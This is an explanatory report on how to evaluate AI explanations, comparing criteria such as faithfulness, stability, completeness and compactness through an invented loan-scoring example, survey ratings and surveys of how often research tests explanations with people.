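# How to measure the quality of an AI explanation: completeness, compactness, plausibility and actionability

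## Explanations, criteria and metrics

Explainable AI research tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people. Many models, especially large neural networks, turn inputs into outputs using millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read the reasons for a decision off those numbers. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) define an explanation as a presentation, in terms a person can understand, of some aspect of how a model reasons, functions or behaves. An explanation can be local, covering one output for one input, or global, covering the model as a whole.

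Many methods can produce explanations, and they often disagree. Krishna and colleagues compared six of them on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of importance. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace much of this disagreement to mathematical assumptions that users of the methods rarely see.

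Much of the research on judging explanations concentrates on faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does) and stability (whether similar inputs get similar explanations). An explanation can have both and still be inadequate for its reader. It may cover too little of the model's behaviour (completeness), include too much detail (compactness), seem unreasonable to someone who knows the subject (plausibility) or leave the user not knowing what to do next (actionability).

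### The loan example

Consider an invented lender that gives every applicant a score and approves at 60 points. Our applicant scores 48, so the lender declines. In the United States a lender in this position must tell the applicant the principal reasons, a duty that survived a 2026 revision of the rules, according to Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. One way to find the reasons is to compare the applicant with somebody who got the loan. Our reference applicant scores 70, and the gap of −22 points breaks down like this:

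| Feature | Our applicant against the reference applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 against 0, at 4 points each | −12 |
| Debt ratio | 50% against 35%, at 0.4 points per percentage point | −6 |
| Income | lower | −3 |
| Time in job | shorter | −2 |
| Number of accounts | 5 against 4, at 1 point each | −1 |
| Age of oldest account | older | +2 |
| Total | 48 points against 70 | −22 |

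The arithmetic follows a method that Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, developed at the US bank Wells Fargo. For a model that simply adds up weighted features, the contribution of feature *k* is

*E*ₖ = *b*ₖ (*x*ₖᴰ − *x*ₖᴬ),

where *b*ₖ is the feature's weight, *x*ₖᴰ its value for the declined applicant and *x*ₖᴬ its value for the approved one. The contributions always sum to the whole gap. (Their model predicts default, so there a positive number counts against the applicant. Our lender's points run the other way.)

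The calculation is harder when features interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the value of another. In that case, Nair and colleagues switch the features from the reference applicant's values to the declined applicant's one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change each feature causes. This average is the feature's Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory. Computing it for six features takes 64 runs of the model, one for each combination of switched and unswitched features. The features in our lender's model don't interact, so every order gives the same answer and the simple formula is enough.

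The numbers depend heavily on the reference. Suppose we had picked a reference applicant with a debt ratio of 50% and everything else unchanged. That reference applicant scores 64 and still gets the loan, but the debt ratio now contributes nothing and drops off the list of reasons, although neither the lender's model nor our applicant has changed. Sarpong and Commey point out that every additive attribution needs a reference, even if nobody states it.

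Nair and colleagues leave open which reference to use for a loan denial. Shanklin and colleagues argue for someone close to the approval line, because the notice has to explain why the lender declined rather than approved, and because the applicant wants to know where the application fell short. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) similarly compares each declined applicant with dozens of real applicants who just passed. By that standard, our reference is a little too far above the approval line, because the table accounts for a gap of 22 points when the applicant needs only 12.

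### Forms of explanation

The table is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. The best-known general methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on Shapley values.

A rule states conditions under which the model gives a certain output. For example, the lender's model declines applicants who have three or more missed payments and a debt ratio of at least 50%. This rule is only approximate, because a very high income could outweigh both. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. With no missed payments, our applicant would have scored 60 and got the loan.

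A written rationale gives the reasons in ordinary prose, for instance "we declined the application because of repeated missed payments and a high level of debt". Language models now write rationales for their own answers, either as a justification beside the answer or as a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps leading to it. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) warns that an explanation of a language model may convince a reader without capturing what happened inside the model.

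A circuit is a small set of components in a neural network, with the connections between them, that together carry out one behaviour. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, has a circuit that identifies which of two people in a sentence is receiving something, so the model can finish the sentence with the right name. Our lender's model is a sum of six terms, so it has no circuits.

### Faithfulness and stability

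Evaluators usually test whether a feature attribution is faithful by removing a feature and checking how the output changes. In single deletion, the evaluator removes or replaces one feature, runs the model again and compares the change in output with the number in the explanation. Giving our applicant a clean payment record raises the score from 48 to 60, which matches the 12 points in the table. If the explanation had listed income at −12, the same test would have exposed the error, because resetting income moves the score by only 3.

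Incremental deletion replaces the features one at a time, starting with the one that the explanation ranks highest. For our applicant, the score rises to 60 at the first step, which reaches the approval line, then to 66, 69, 71 and 72, and falls to 70 when the one favourable feature is replaced. If the five harmful features were replaced in the opposite order, the score would rise to 49, 51, 54 and 60, reaching the line only at the fourth step. Evaluators turn such a curve into a single number, often the area under or over it, and Nauta and colleagues advise comparing the result with that of a random ranking.

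A well-known weakness of deletion is that it can produce inputs that never occur. If the number of accounts is set to zero but the age of the oldest account stays at ten years, the input describes a person who cannot exist, and the model's response is weak evidence of how it treats real people. Some researchers avoid this problem by retraining the model without the deleted features, but Nauta and colleagues object that the test then no longer evaluates the original model.

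A deeper difficulty is that reasonable tests of faithfulness can contradict each other. Take an explanation that simply selects a set of features *R*, and write *s* for the strength of the model's support for its decision. Two common metrics are

comprehensiveness = *s*(all features) − *s*(all features except *R*),

sufficiency = *s*(all features) − *s*(only *R*).

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the features that matter should weaken the decision. Sufficiency should be low, because those features alone should support the decision. Suppose a lender applies a single penalty to applicants who have missed payments, a high debt ratio, or both, and an explanation for an applicant with both names only the missed payments. If the missed payments are removed, the debt ratio still triggers the penalty, so comprehensiveness is zero and the explanation looks worthless. The missed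 payments also trigger the penalty on their own, so sufficiency is zero and the explanation looks perfect by that metric.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two metrics and a third, infidelity, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity is the average squared error when one uses the attribution to predict how the output will change. They argue that the metrics can disagree because a list of features can be read in different ways. One reader takes it as "the decision depends on these", another as "these were enough for the decision", and a test can only check one reading at a time. Measurements also show disagreement. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports that a new faithfulness metric had a rank correlation of 0.63 with one established faithfulness metric but only 0.12 with infidelity. Calling an explanation "faithful"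 therefore means little without naming the test used.

To measure stability, the evaluator changes the input slightly, checks that the model's output stays nearly the same, generates a second explanation and measures how similar the two explanations are, for example by rank correlation or by the overlap between their top few features. If our applicant's debt ratio rises from 50% to 51%, the score falls from 48 to 47.6. The debt contribution becomes −6.4, while the other contributions and the ranking stay the same.

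"Stability" also has a second meaning. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) computes it by running the same explanation method ten times on the same input and averaging the correlation between the results, which makes sense for methods that involve random sampling. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) call that property "consistency" and reserve "continuity" for the comparison of similar inputs, which this report calls stability.

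High stability does not prove that an explanation is good. A method that attributed every refusal to missed payments, whatever the model did, would be perfectly stable. A faithful explanation also has to change abruptly where the model's output does, for example if the model deducts points once the debt ratio passes 45%.

Both properties can be measured without users. The calculations take a model, some inputs and a method for generating explanations, and a program can repeat them thousands of times. Because no user is involved, the score is the same whether the explanation is for a loan officer, a regulator or the applicant.

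### Criterion, metric and outcome

*Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three things that people who write about good explanations often confuse: criteria, metrics and outcomes. A criterion is a property that a good explanation should have, such as compactness. A metric is a procedure that turns the criterion into a number, such as counting the features in the explanation. An outcome is what happens when somebody uses the explanation, such as an engineer finding a bug or a doctor making a better decision. In the loan case, suppose that one of the three missed payments belongs to another customer with the same name. The relevant outcome could be the share of applicants who notice the mistake and dispute it.

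An explanation can score well on a metric without meeting the criterion. For example, a method could merge all six of our features into one called "creditworthiness" and get the best possible feature count, but the applicant would learn nothing. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes that anyone who publishes a metric should also publish a standard description of it, including the property it targets, its assumptions, when it fails and how the score can be raised without improving the explanation.

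A sensible calculation does not guarantee a useful explanation either. Shanklin and colleagues give an example from credit, on a scale where higher numbers mean a greater risk of default. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 independently, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each half of the pair, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either half of the pair would cut the risk by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the lender's figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it. The calculation shared out the difference in risk fairly, as its designers intended, but an applicant looking for errors needed to know which corrections would reduce the risk most.

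Shanklin and colleagues also show that ranking reasons by the effect of correcting each one alone does not solve the problem in every case. With the either-or penalty described earlier, correcting only one factor changes nothing, so neither would be listed as a reason.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, argues that even the usefulness of stability or brevity is a hypothesis, which researchers should test against people's performance on a particular task before they rely on the metric. This standard seems right for any claim that an explanation helps somebody, but it is stricter than necessary for the narrower claim that an attribution matches a model's behaviour under a stated test.

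### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) provides the standard classification of ways to test explanations, ordered from the most realistic and expensive kind of test to the cheapest.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing real tasks. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, the evaluator has doctors use it for diagnosis and counts errors caught or diagnoses improved. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest a baseline, which is how much explanations written by people help others do the same task. For our lender, such a study might give actual declined applicants their notices and count how many find mistakes in their records or succeed on a second application.

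Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people doing a simplified task. Participants can be members of the public, who are cheaper and easier to recruit in large numbers. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input (a test of simulatability), or say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. For example, a researcher could show volunteers our table and ask whether the applicant would have got the loan with two missed payments instead of three. The correct answer is no, because the score would be 52.

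Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal definition, such as the number of features or the result of a deletion test, as a proxy for quality, and involves no people. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly for kinds of explanation that studies with people have already validated, but also allow it when a method is still immature or experiments on people would be unethical. The need for prior validation is easy to forget because the metric can be calculated without it.

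Many metrics take little effort to apply because they don't need human participants. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted such metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups and observed that few come with a threshold for what counts as good. Tests with people are much rarer. Among 312 papers that introduced an explanation method between 2014 and 2020, Nauta and colleagues found that 33% offered only hand-picked examples as evidence and 22% included a user study. Fewer than a quarter of those studies recruited domain experts, or about one in twenty of all 312 papers.

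## Choosing criteria for a user and a purpose

Researchers have proposed far more criteria than anyone could test at once, so an evaluator has to decide which ones matter in each case. Published catalogues are a good starting point. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) sorts the requirements that other researchers had stated, or applied without stating, into five groups. Functional requirements concern the models and data that a method works with. Operational requirements include the intended audience and purpose, and usability requirements describe what makes an explanation good for its reader. The safety group includes how much an explanation reveals about the model or its training data, and the validation group covers how the developers tested the method.

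Several of the usability requirements resemble the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, under which speakers should make only claims they have evidence for, give no more information than necessary, stay relevant and avoid ambiguity. Sokol and Flach regard an explanation as a contribution to a conversation, so they expect similar rules to apply.

Liao and colleagues built their list of twelve criteria mainly from Sokol and Flach's usability group and a 2019 survey by Carvalho, Pereira and Cardoso. Nauta and colleagues drew twelve properties from the conceptual literature and grouped them by whether they mostly concern the explanation's content, its presentation or its user. Because the first list borrows from Sokol and Flach, agreement between the two is weak evidence that either contains the right criteria.

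The table matches the entries by meaning. Some matches are only approximate.

| Idea | Liao and colleagues | Nauta and colleagues | Sokol and Flach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth to the model | Faithfulness | Correctness (content) | Soundness |
| Coverage of the model | Completeness | Completeness (content) | Completeness |
| Similar explanations for similar inputs | Stability | Continuity (content) | Consistency (safety group) |
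| Same explanation on every run | – | Consistency (content) | Stability (safety group) |
| Contrast with other possible outputs | – | Contrastivity (content) | – |
| Brevity | Compactness | Compactness (presentation) | Parsimony |
| Ease of understanding | Comprehensibility | Covariate complexity (content), composition (presentation) | Complexity |
| Disclosure of the model's certainty | Uncertainty communication | Confidence (presentation) | Explanation quality (safety group) |
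| Disclosure of the explanation's limits | Translucence | – | Contextfullness |
| Fit with the reader's knowledge | Coherence | Coherence (user) | Coherence |
| Help with the next step | Actionability | Context (user) | Actionability |
| Fit with the reader's needs | Personalisation | Context (user) | Personalisation |
| Room for questions or corrections | Interactivity | Controllability (user) | Interactiveness |
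| New information | Novelty | – | Novelty |
| Preference for recent causes | – | – | Chronology |

### Conflicting names

These catalogues use "stability" in both senses. Liao and colleagues apply it to similar inputs, while Sokol and Flach apply it to repeated runs on the same input. "Consistency" is just as easy to confuse, because Sokol and Flach use it for similar inputs and Nauta and colleagues use it for repeated runs.

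"Completeness" appears in all three catalogues but has several meanings. Nauta and colleagues divide it into reasoning-completeness, which is how much of the model's internal working the explanation describes, and output-completeness, which is how fully it accounts for the model's outputs. Liao and colleagues call an explanation complete if it covers every component the AI uses or if it helps the user understand many other recommendations. Sokol and Flach require the second of these, that the explanation generalise beyond the original case. Our lender's table meets the first of Liao and colleagues' conditions because it lists all six features. It does badly by Sokol and Flach's definition, since the contributions compare one applicant with one reference and would be different for the next applicant.

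Researchers define "fidelity" differently, so one paper could report a result as faithfulness and another could report the same result as completeness. Liao and colleagues use the word as a synonym for faithfulness, while Sokol and Flach use it for soundness and completeness together. Nauta and colleagues use it for a test of output-completeness that checks whether the explanation and the model produce the same output for the same input. Sokol and Flach recommend almost the same comparison as a measure of soundness.

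"Context" also has different meanings in different papers. Liao and colleagues define a usage context as the purpose for which someone wants an explanation, while Nauta and colleagues use "context" to mean the explanation's relevance to the user. Sokol and Flach's "contextfullness" includes stating the conditions under which an explanation holds. Liao and colleagues call this translucence, but Sokol and Flach use "translucent" for a method that discloses which data and parts of the model an explanation came from.

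"Coherence" means plausibility in all three catalogues. Elsewhere it can also mean that the parts of an explanation fit together, a sense that Nauta and colleagues explicitly exclude. An evaluator who takes a criterion from any catalogue should copy its definition along with its name.

### Other criteria and trade-offs

Besides faithfulness, stability, completeness, compactness, plausibility and actionability, Liao and colleagues list six criteria:

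- Comprehensibility is ease of understanding. "DTI 50/35: −6" is a very short account of our applicant's debt ratio, but few applicants could read it.
- Interactivity allows follow-up questions, such as what the score would be with two missed payments.
- Translucence is openness about the explanation's own limits. Our table would need a note that the contributions depend on the chosen reference applicant.
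- Uncertainty communication tells the user how confident the model is in its output. In 2022, Liao and colleagues knew of no established way to measure it.
- Novelty is information the reader did not already have. A loan officer learns little from hearing that missed payments lower a score.
- Personalisation adapts the detail and wording to the reader, so an applicant and the lender's statistician would get different versions.

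Improving an explanation on one criterion often makes it worse on another. More complete explanations tend to be longer. If the lender's model rewarded some behaviour that every banker considers risky, a faithful explanation would look implausible. Sokol and Flach add that the applicant's and lender's interests conflict, because an exact counterfactual tells the applicant what to change but also reveals the model's thresholds to people who want to game it. One of their remedies is to give only a direction of change, such as "slightly more", which protects the lender but gives the applicant a less precise target.

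Nauta and colleagues advise evaluators to choose several tests that together cover as many of the twelve properties as possible. Liao and colleagues want evaluators to set priorities according to the purpose. Broad coverage makes it harder for developers to report only the criteria on which their method does well. But when two explanations each win on some criteria, someone has to decide which criteria matter most before choosing between them. Evaluators can do both by testing broadly and setting their priorities before they see any scores.

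### Two surveys on what matters when

Liao and colleagues asked people how important each of their twelve criteria is for six purposes:

- model improvement, such as debugging
- capability assessment, which means finding out what a system can and cannot do
- decision support, where a user considers a recommendation from the AI
- adapting control, where a user adjusts how the system behaves
- domain learning, where a user wants to learn about the subject itself
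- model auditing, such as checking that a model complies with the law

Invitations to the first survey went to 25 researchers who had published substantially on explainable AI, with a request to forward the invitation. Thirty-five experts took part, 22 of whom described themselves as very knowledgeable about the topic. The survey randomly assigned each expert to one of five applications: personal investment, loan evaluation, hiring, medical diagnosis or predicting whether an offender will reoffend. The experts rated every criterion for each purpose on a five-point scale from "not important" to "very important", but only the 33 with experience in model development rated the criteria for model improvement.

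The second survey recruited crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who owned financial assets, and asked them about an AI that helps with personal investment. The workers first completed twelve training tasks, one per criterion, choosing which of two explanations of a film recommendation better met the criterion's definition. Only those who got at least half right could continue. Liao and colleagues excluded five people who finished in under ten minutes, which left 32. This survey left out model improvement because most crowd workers have no experience of it.

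The table gives the mean ratings, with experts first and end users second. The last column combines both groups.

| Criterion | Model improvement (experts only) | Capability assessment | Decision support | Adapting control | Domain learning | Auditing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.61 | 4.09 / 4.12 | 4.14 / 4.31 | 4.26 / 4.38 | 4.20 / 4.28 | 4.54 / 4.78 | 4.31 |
| Translucence | 4.06 | 4.40 / 4.06 | 4.11 / 4.38 | 4.29 / 4.44 | 4.23 / 4.09 | 4.43 / 4.28 | 4.27 |
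| Uncertainty | 4.24 | 4.29 / 4.19 | 4.26 / 4.38 | 4.31 / 4.38 | 3.83 / 4.25 | 4.00 / 4.12 | 4.20 |
| Stability | 4.27 | 4.00 / 4.12 | 3.83 / 3.94 | 4.00 / 4.19 | 4.17 / 4.38 | 3.83 / 4.12 | 4.05 |
| Interactivity | 3.33 | 3.80 / 3.75 | 4.29 / 3.81 | 4.31 / 3.97 | 3.86 / 4.03 | 3.89 / 3.97 | 3.97 |
| Comprehensibility | 3.94 | 4.20 / 4.28 | 3.97 / 4.19 | 3.63 / 3.81 | 4.14 / 4.25 | 3.49 / 3.72 | 3.96 |
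| Completeness | 3.67 | 3.23 / 3.69 | 3.11 / 3.59 | 3.80 / 3.72 | 4.00 / 4.09 | 4.37 / 4.19 | 3.78 |
| Actionability | 3.48 | 3.69 / 3.88 | 3.91 / 4.03 | 3.86 / 4.03 | 3.29 / 3.84 | 3.06 / 3.66 | 3.72 |
| Personalisation | 2.67 | 3.63 / 4.28 | 3.43 / 3.75 | 2.94 / 4.09 | 3.57 / 4.06 | 2.57 / 3.19 | 3.54 |
| Plausibility | 3.18 | 3.54 / 3.84 | 3.17 / 3.72 | 3.46 / 3.66 | 3.03 / 3.72 | 2.97 / 3.59 | 3.46 |
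| Compactness | 3.42 | 4.00 / 3.12 | 3.31 / 2.84 | 3.31 / 2.78 | 3.60 / 3.59 | 3.03 / 2.62 | 3.22 |
| Novelty | 2.88 | 2.51 / 3.00 | 3.20 / 3.16 | 2.91 / 2.88 | 3.17 / 3.06 | 2.37 / 3.12 | 2.93 |

Faithfulness ranked first overall, which supports the field's focus on it. Translucence and uncertainty followed closely, although few explanation methods offered either at the time.

Completeness was rated much more important for auditing than for decision support, averaging 4.28 and 3.34 respectively with both groups combined. An auditor has to check the whole model, but someone deciding on a single recommendation can often ignore most of it. One expert commented that, for a single decision, knowing how certain the model is matters much more.

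Compactness ranked second to last. Experts and end users disagreed about it most clearly for capability assessment, where experts rated it 4.00 and end users 3.12. Experts apparently expected newcomers to want short explanations, while end users cared more about explanations that were easy to understand and suited to them.

These low ratings for compactness are weak evidence that people tolerate long explanations, because the participants rated a definition and did not have to use a long explanation to make a decision. Liao and colleagues suspect that comprehensibility, which was rated much higher, is closer to what people want from a short explanation.

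Actionability ranked in the middle. Liao and colleagues suggest this may be because more specific criteria already captured what users needed to reach their goals. The choice of purposes may also have lowered its ranking. None of the six involves a person trying to reverse a decision about themselves, so we can learn little from the ratings about what our declined applicant needs.

Among the experts, the purpose significantly changed the relative importance of the criteria (*p* = 0.038). The application did not have a significant effect (*p* = 0.371), but with about seven experts per application, the survey could easily have missed an effect. Experts and end users differed significantly in their general priorities (*p* = 0.002), but not in how those priorities changed with the purpose (*p* = 0.529). The compactness gap for capability assessment is therefore consistent with a general difference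 between the groups, and the survey does not show that the gap is specific to this purpose.

### From ratings to weights

Liao and colleagues propose using the ratings to decide where an explanation method is suitable. An evaluator scores the method on every criterion, multiplies each score by that criterion's importance for a given purpose, and adds up the results:

*S* = *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*m*₁₂,

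where *m* is the method's score on a criterion and *w* the criterion's importance rating. A low total warns against using the method for that purpose. For example, explanations that show similar past cases may communicate uncertainty well and be easy to understand, but do poorly on stability and completeness. Liao and colleagues expect such explanations to get a high total for decision support and a low one for auditing, and they say that earlier studies with users point the same way.

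Suppose our lender compares the six-row table with a notice that gives two reasons, using only completeness and compactness. The table scores 1.0 on completeness and 0.4 on compactness, and the notice scores 0.5 and 1.0. If the lender weights these scores by the combined ratings for auditing (4.28 for completeness and 2.84 for compactness), the table scores higher, 5.42 to 4.98. With the ratings for decision support (3.34 and 3.09), the notice scores higher, 4.76 to 4.58.

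I chose those scores with care, because most others would give the same winner for both purposes.

The purpose changes whether the notice or the table scores higher only if the notice's lead on compactness is between 1.08 and 1.51 times the table's lead on completeness. Participants rated nearly everything between 2.5 and 4.8, so the weights differ too little to reflect a strong priority.

A weighted sum also lets a strength on one criterion offset a failure on another. An explanation that misrepresents the model could make up for it by being short and pleasant to read, which no auditor should accept. The sum may also count the same merit twice when it includes related criteria, such as compactness and comprehensibility, and it can't include criteria that have no established metric.

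Liao and colleagues urge caution about the ratings, because the samples were small and stated opinions may not match how people perceive and use real explanations. Their second suggestion is safer. They advise evaluators who cannot run a full study to concentrate on the criteria rated highest for their purpose. The ratings are good enough for choosing those criteria, provided the evaluator treats faithfulness as a minimum requirement when it is necessary for the purpose.

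### Different readers

More recent medical research suggests that the audience matters. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence*, a news report from November 2026, describes a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients judged AI explanations in clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations in terms of causes and mechanisms, but the patient group reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactual reasoning. However, people can be satisfied with an explanation that misleads them.

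A study by Xuhai Xu and colleagues also looked at decisions. It appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* explains that participants saw images of skin conditions with an AI prediction. Some versions gave only the prediction and a confidence level, while others added similar images, a heat map of the important regions or a language model's explanation in plain words. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that lay participants were more inclined to accept the AI's advice uncritically, and that experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. The lay participants judged whether a mole was cancerous, while the physicians had the harder job of listing possible diagnoses, so the comparison doesn't isolate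 the effect of expertise. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that an explanation that works for doctors is safe for patients.

Developers and users can also want different things. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on the AI's output in their existing work, while the AI experts focused more on technical characteristics and performance metrics. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common this difference is, but the findings suggest that developers should ask users before choosing criteria for them.

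For our lender, the criteria could depend on who will use the explanation. An auditor checking the model for discrimination needs faithfulness, translucence and completeness, and can accept a long document. A loan officer reviewing borderline cases needs to know how certain the model's prediction is and to understand the explanation quickly. The applicant needs true reasons in plain language and a way to act on them, such as disputing an error or paying down debt. A single explanation is unlikely to be best for all three.

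### What evaluators measure in practice

Evaluations match these priorities poorly. Nauta and colleagues found that 58% of the 312 papers introducing a method used some quantitative evaluation, but most of those measured only one or two of the twelve properties. Plausibility and output-completeness were the most common choices. In their wider collection of 361 papers, they list about 60 that tested plausibility by comparing explanations with domain knowledge, but only two that checked the accuracy of an explanation's confidence estimates and two that measured how hard it would be to act on a counterfactual. Participants in Liao and colleagues' surveys ranked uncertainty third and plausibility tenth. Nauta and colleagues' collection ends in 2020, so current practice may be better.

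Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, illustrate why the choice of criteria matters. They asked 33 physicians to rate explanations for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. A written report combined with boxes marking the relevant parts of the image came out best. Yet across all the methods tested, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses from the AI, which the four ratings alone would not have revealed.

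Estimates of how often researchers involve people vary widely. Nauta and colleagues' figure for user studies was 22%, and it hardly changed from year to year. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 0.7%. They collected 18,254 papers on explainable AI from Scopus, a large database of research publications, and narrowed them to 253 whose titles or abstracts contained terms suggesting human involvement. After reading those, they counted 128 with a human evaluation.

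Part of the gap comes from which papers each team considered. Nauta and colleagues included only papers from twelve leading computer science conferences that introduced an explanation method. Suh and colleagues included any paper that matched their keywords, except reviews, workshop papers and papers in other languages, so their total can include papers that only apply an existing method.

The search terms probably explain much of the rest. To make the shortlist, a paper's title or abstract had to contain a word such as "human" or "user" followed immediately by one such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so an abstract that mentioned only a "user study" would not qualify. Wagner and Schlippe's abstract, which describes a "survey of 33 physicians", would not qualify either. Suh and colleagues counted the other 18,001 papers as having no human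 evaluation without reading them.

The 0.7% figure is therefore a minimum. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise it only to 7%, but they offer no evidence that the error is no larger than that, and Nauta and colleagues' figure of 22% is about thirty times higher. For new methods at major conferences, 22% is the better estimate because it comes from reading the papers.

Suh and colleagues removed 16 irrelevant papers from their shortlist and found that 109 of the remaining 237 had no human evaluation, although their titles or abstracts suggested one. Some of these papers claimed that their method was explainable by design, and others only compared its output with human annotations. Of the 128 papers that did involve people, 13 didn't report how many, and several relied on two or three domain experts. Many asked participants whether something was explainable, or had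 them choose between the new explanation and an obviously worse one. Neither method tests whether an explanation serves a particular user's purpose.

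## Measuring completeness

Each meaning of "completeness" is measured differently, and an explanation can score well on one measure and badly on another. Evaluators may add up the contributions, remove or keep the listed features, compare the explanation's predictions with the model's, count the cases a rule covers, or check how much of the model's internal reasoning the explanation shows.

### Attributions that add up

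The strictest definition applies to feature attributions. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call an attribution complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a reference input, or baseline:

*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′).

Here *F* is the model, *x* the input, *x*′ the baseline and *a*ᵢ the contribution of feature *i*. Our lender's table meets this condition because its six contributions sum to −22. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that the condition gives meaning to the size and sign of each number. Without it, a method could multiply every contribution by ten and still produce the same ranking.

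Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, integrated gradients, always satisfies the condition. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes slightly. The gradient at the input alone can miss an important feature. Suppose our lender stopped deducting points after the third missed payment. For an applicant with five, one more or one fewer would make no difference, so the gradient would be zero even though missed payments had cost 12 points. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by moving in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adding up the gradients on the way:

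*a*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] dα.

The contributions sum to the total change in output for the same reason that adding up a car's speed at every moment gives the distance travelled. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations give a good enough approximation.

Shapley values have the same property. Economists who study cost sharing call it "efficiency", according to *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024). That paper also covers random baselines, where the contributions sum to the model's output minus its average output over the baselines. If our lender used past applicants as the baselines and they scored 65 on average, the contributions would sum to −17.

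An attribution can satisfy the condition and still be wrong, for example by blaming all 22 points on our applicant's time in the job. Two reasonable methods can also satisfy it and disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model whose output is the smaller of two inputs. The baseline is 0 and 0, the input is 1 and 3, and the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives the first feature all the credit, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each feature half, because whichever one changes last produces the whole rise. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". They describe completeness as a sanity check, which matters most when people use the model's score as a number, for example to set an insurance premium.

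### Two percentages for the same notice

The full table is complete by construction, so checking the sum is useful only when someone shortens the explanation. Suppose the lender's notice gives two reasons, missed payments and the debt ratio, which together account for 18 points. The notice then covers 82% of the net gap of 22 points (18/22). If we ignore the signs, the six features moved the score by a total of 26 points (12 + 6 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 2), and the notice covers only 69% of that total (18/26).

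The 82% is the share of the shortfall that the applicant can now account for. This measure can exceed 100%. A notice listing all five harmful features would cover 24 points against a shortfall of 22, or 109%, and adding the favourable feature would bring the figure back down to 100%.

The 69% measures how much of the model's activity the notice reveals, and it can't exceed 100%. It also reflects effects that cancel out. If the lender's model also added 10 points for the applicant's postcode and deducted 10 for the applicant's occupation, the gap would still be 22 points and the notice would still cover 82% of it, but the notice's share of the total movement would fall to 18/46, or 39%. An auditor would want to know about both omitted effects, particularly if the lender shouldn't be using postcodes, but an applicant asking why the score was so low could reasonably ignore them.

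### Checks on the output

The interventions behind sufficiency and comprehensiveness can also test completeness. Nauta and colleagues call these tests the preservation check and the deletion check. If an explanation is output-complete, the decision should stay the same when evaluators keep only the features it includes, and change when they neutralise those features.

We neutralise a feature by giving it the reference applicant's value. The two-reason notice passes both checks. If we neutralise everything except missed payments and the debt ratio, the score is 52 and the lender still declines. If we neutralise only those two, the score is 66 and the lender approves. But a notice that mentions only missed payments also passes, with scores of 58 and 60, although it accounts for just 12 of the 22 points.

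As with incremental deletion, evaluators should compare the result with those for randomly chosen features. Four of the 15 pairs of features, including missed payments and number of accounts, pass both checks, so a random pair has about a one-in-four chance of looking complete. At the extreme, an explanation that highlights an entire image is output-complete even if its importance scores are wrong.

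### Surrogates and rules

A surrogate is a simple model, such as a small decision tree, that imitates a complicated one. Evaluators usually measure its completeness by fidelity, the share of cases in which the two models give the same output. For rules, they often measure coverage, the share of cases to which the rules apply.

Suppose we test the earlier rule about missed payments and high debt on 100 applicants, of whom the lender declines 40. The rule applies to 15 applicants, and the lender declines 14 of those.

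| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 15 of 100 applicants | 15% |
| Share of refusals explained | 14 of 40 refusals | 35% |
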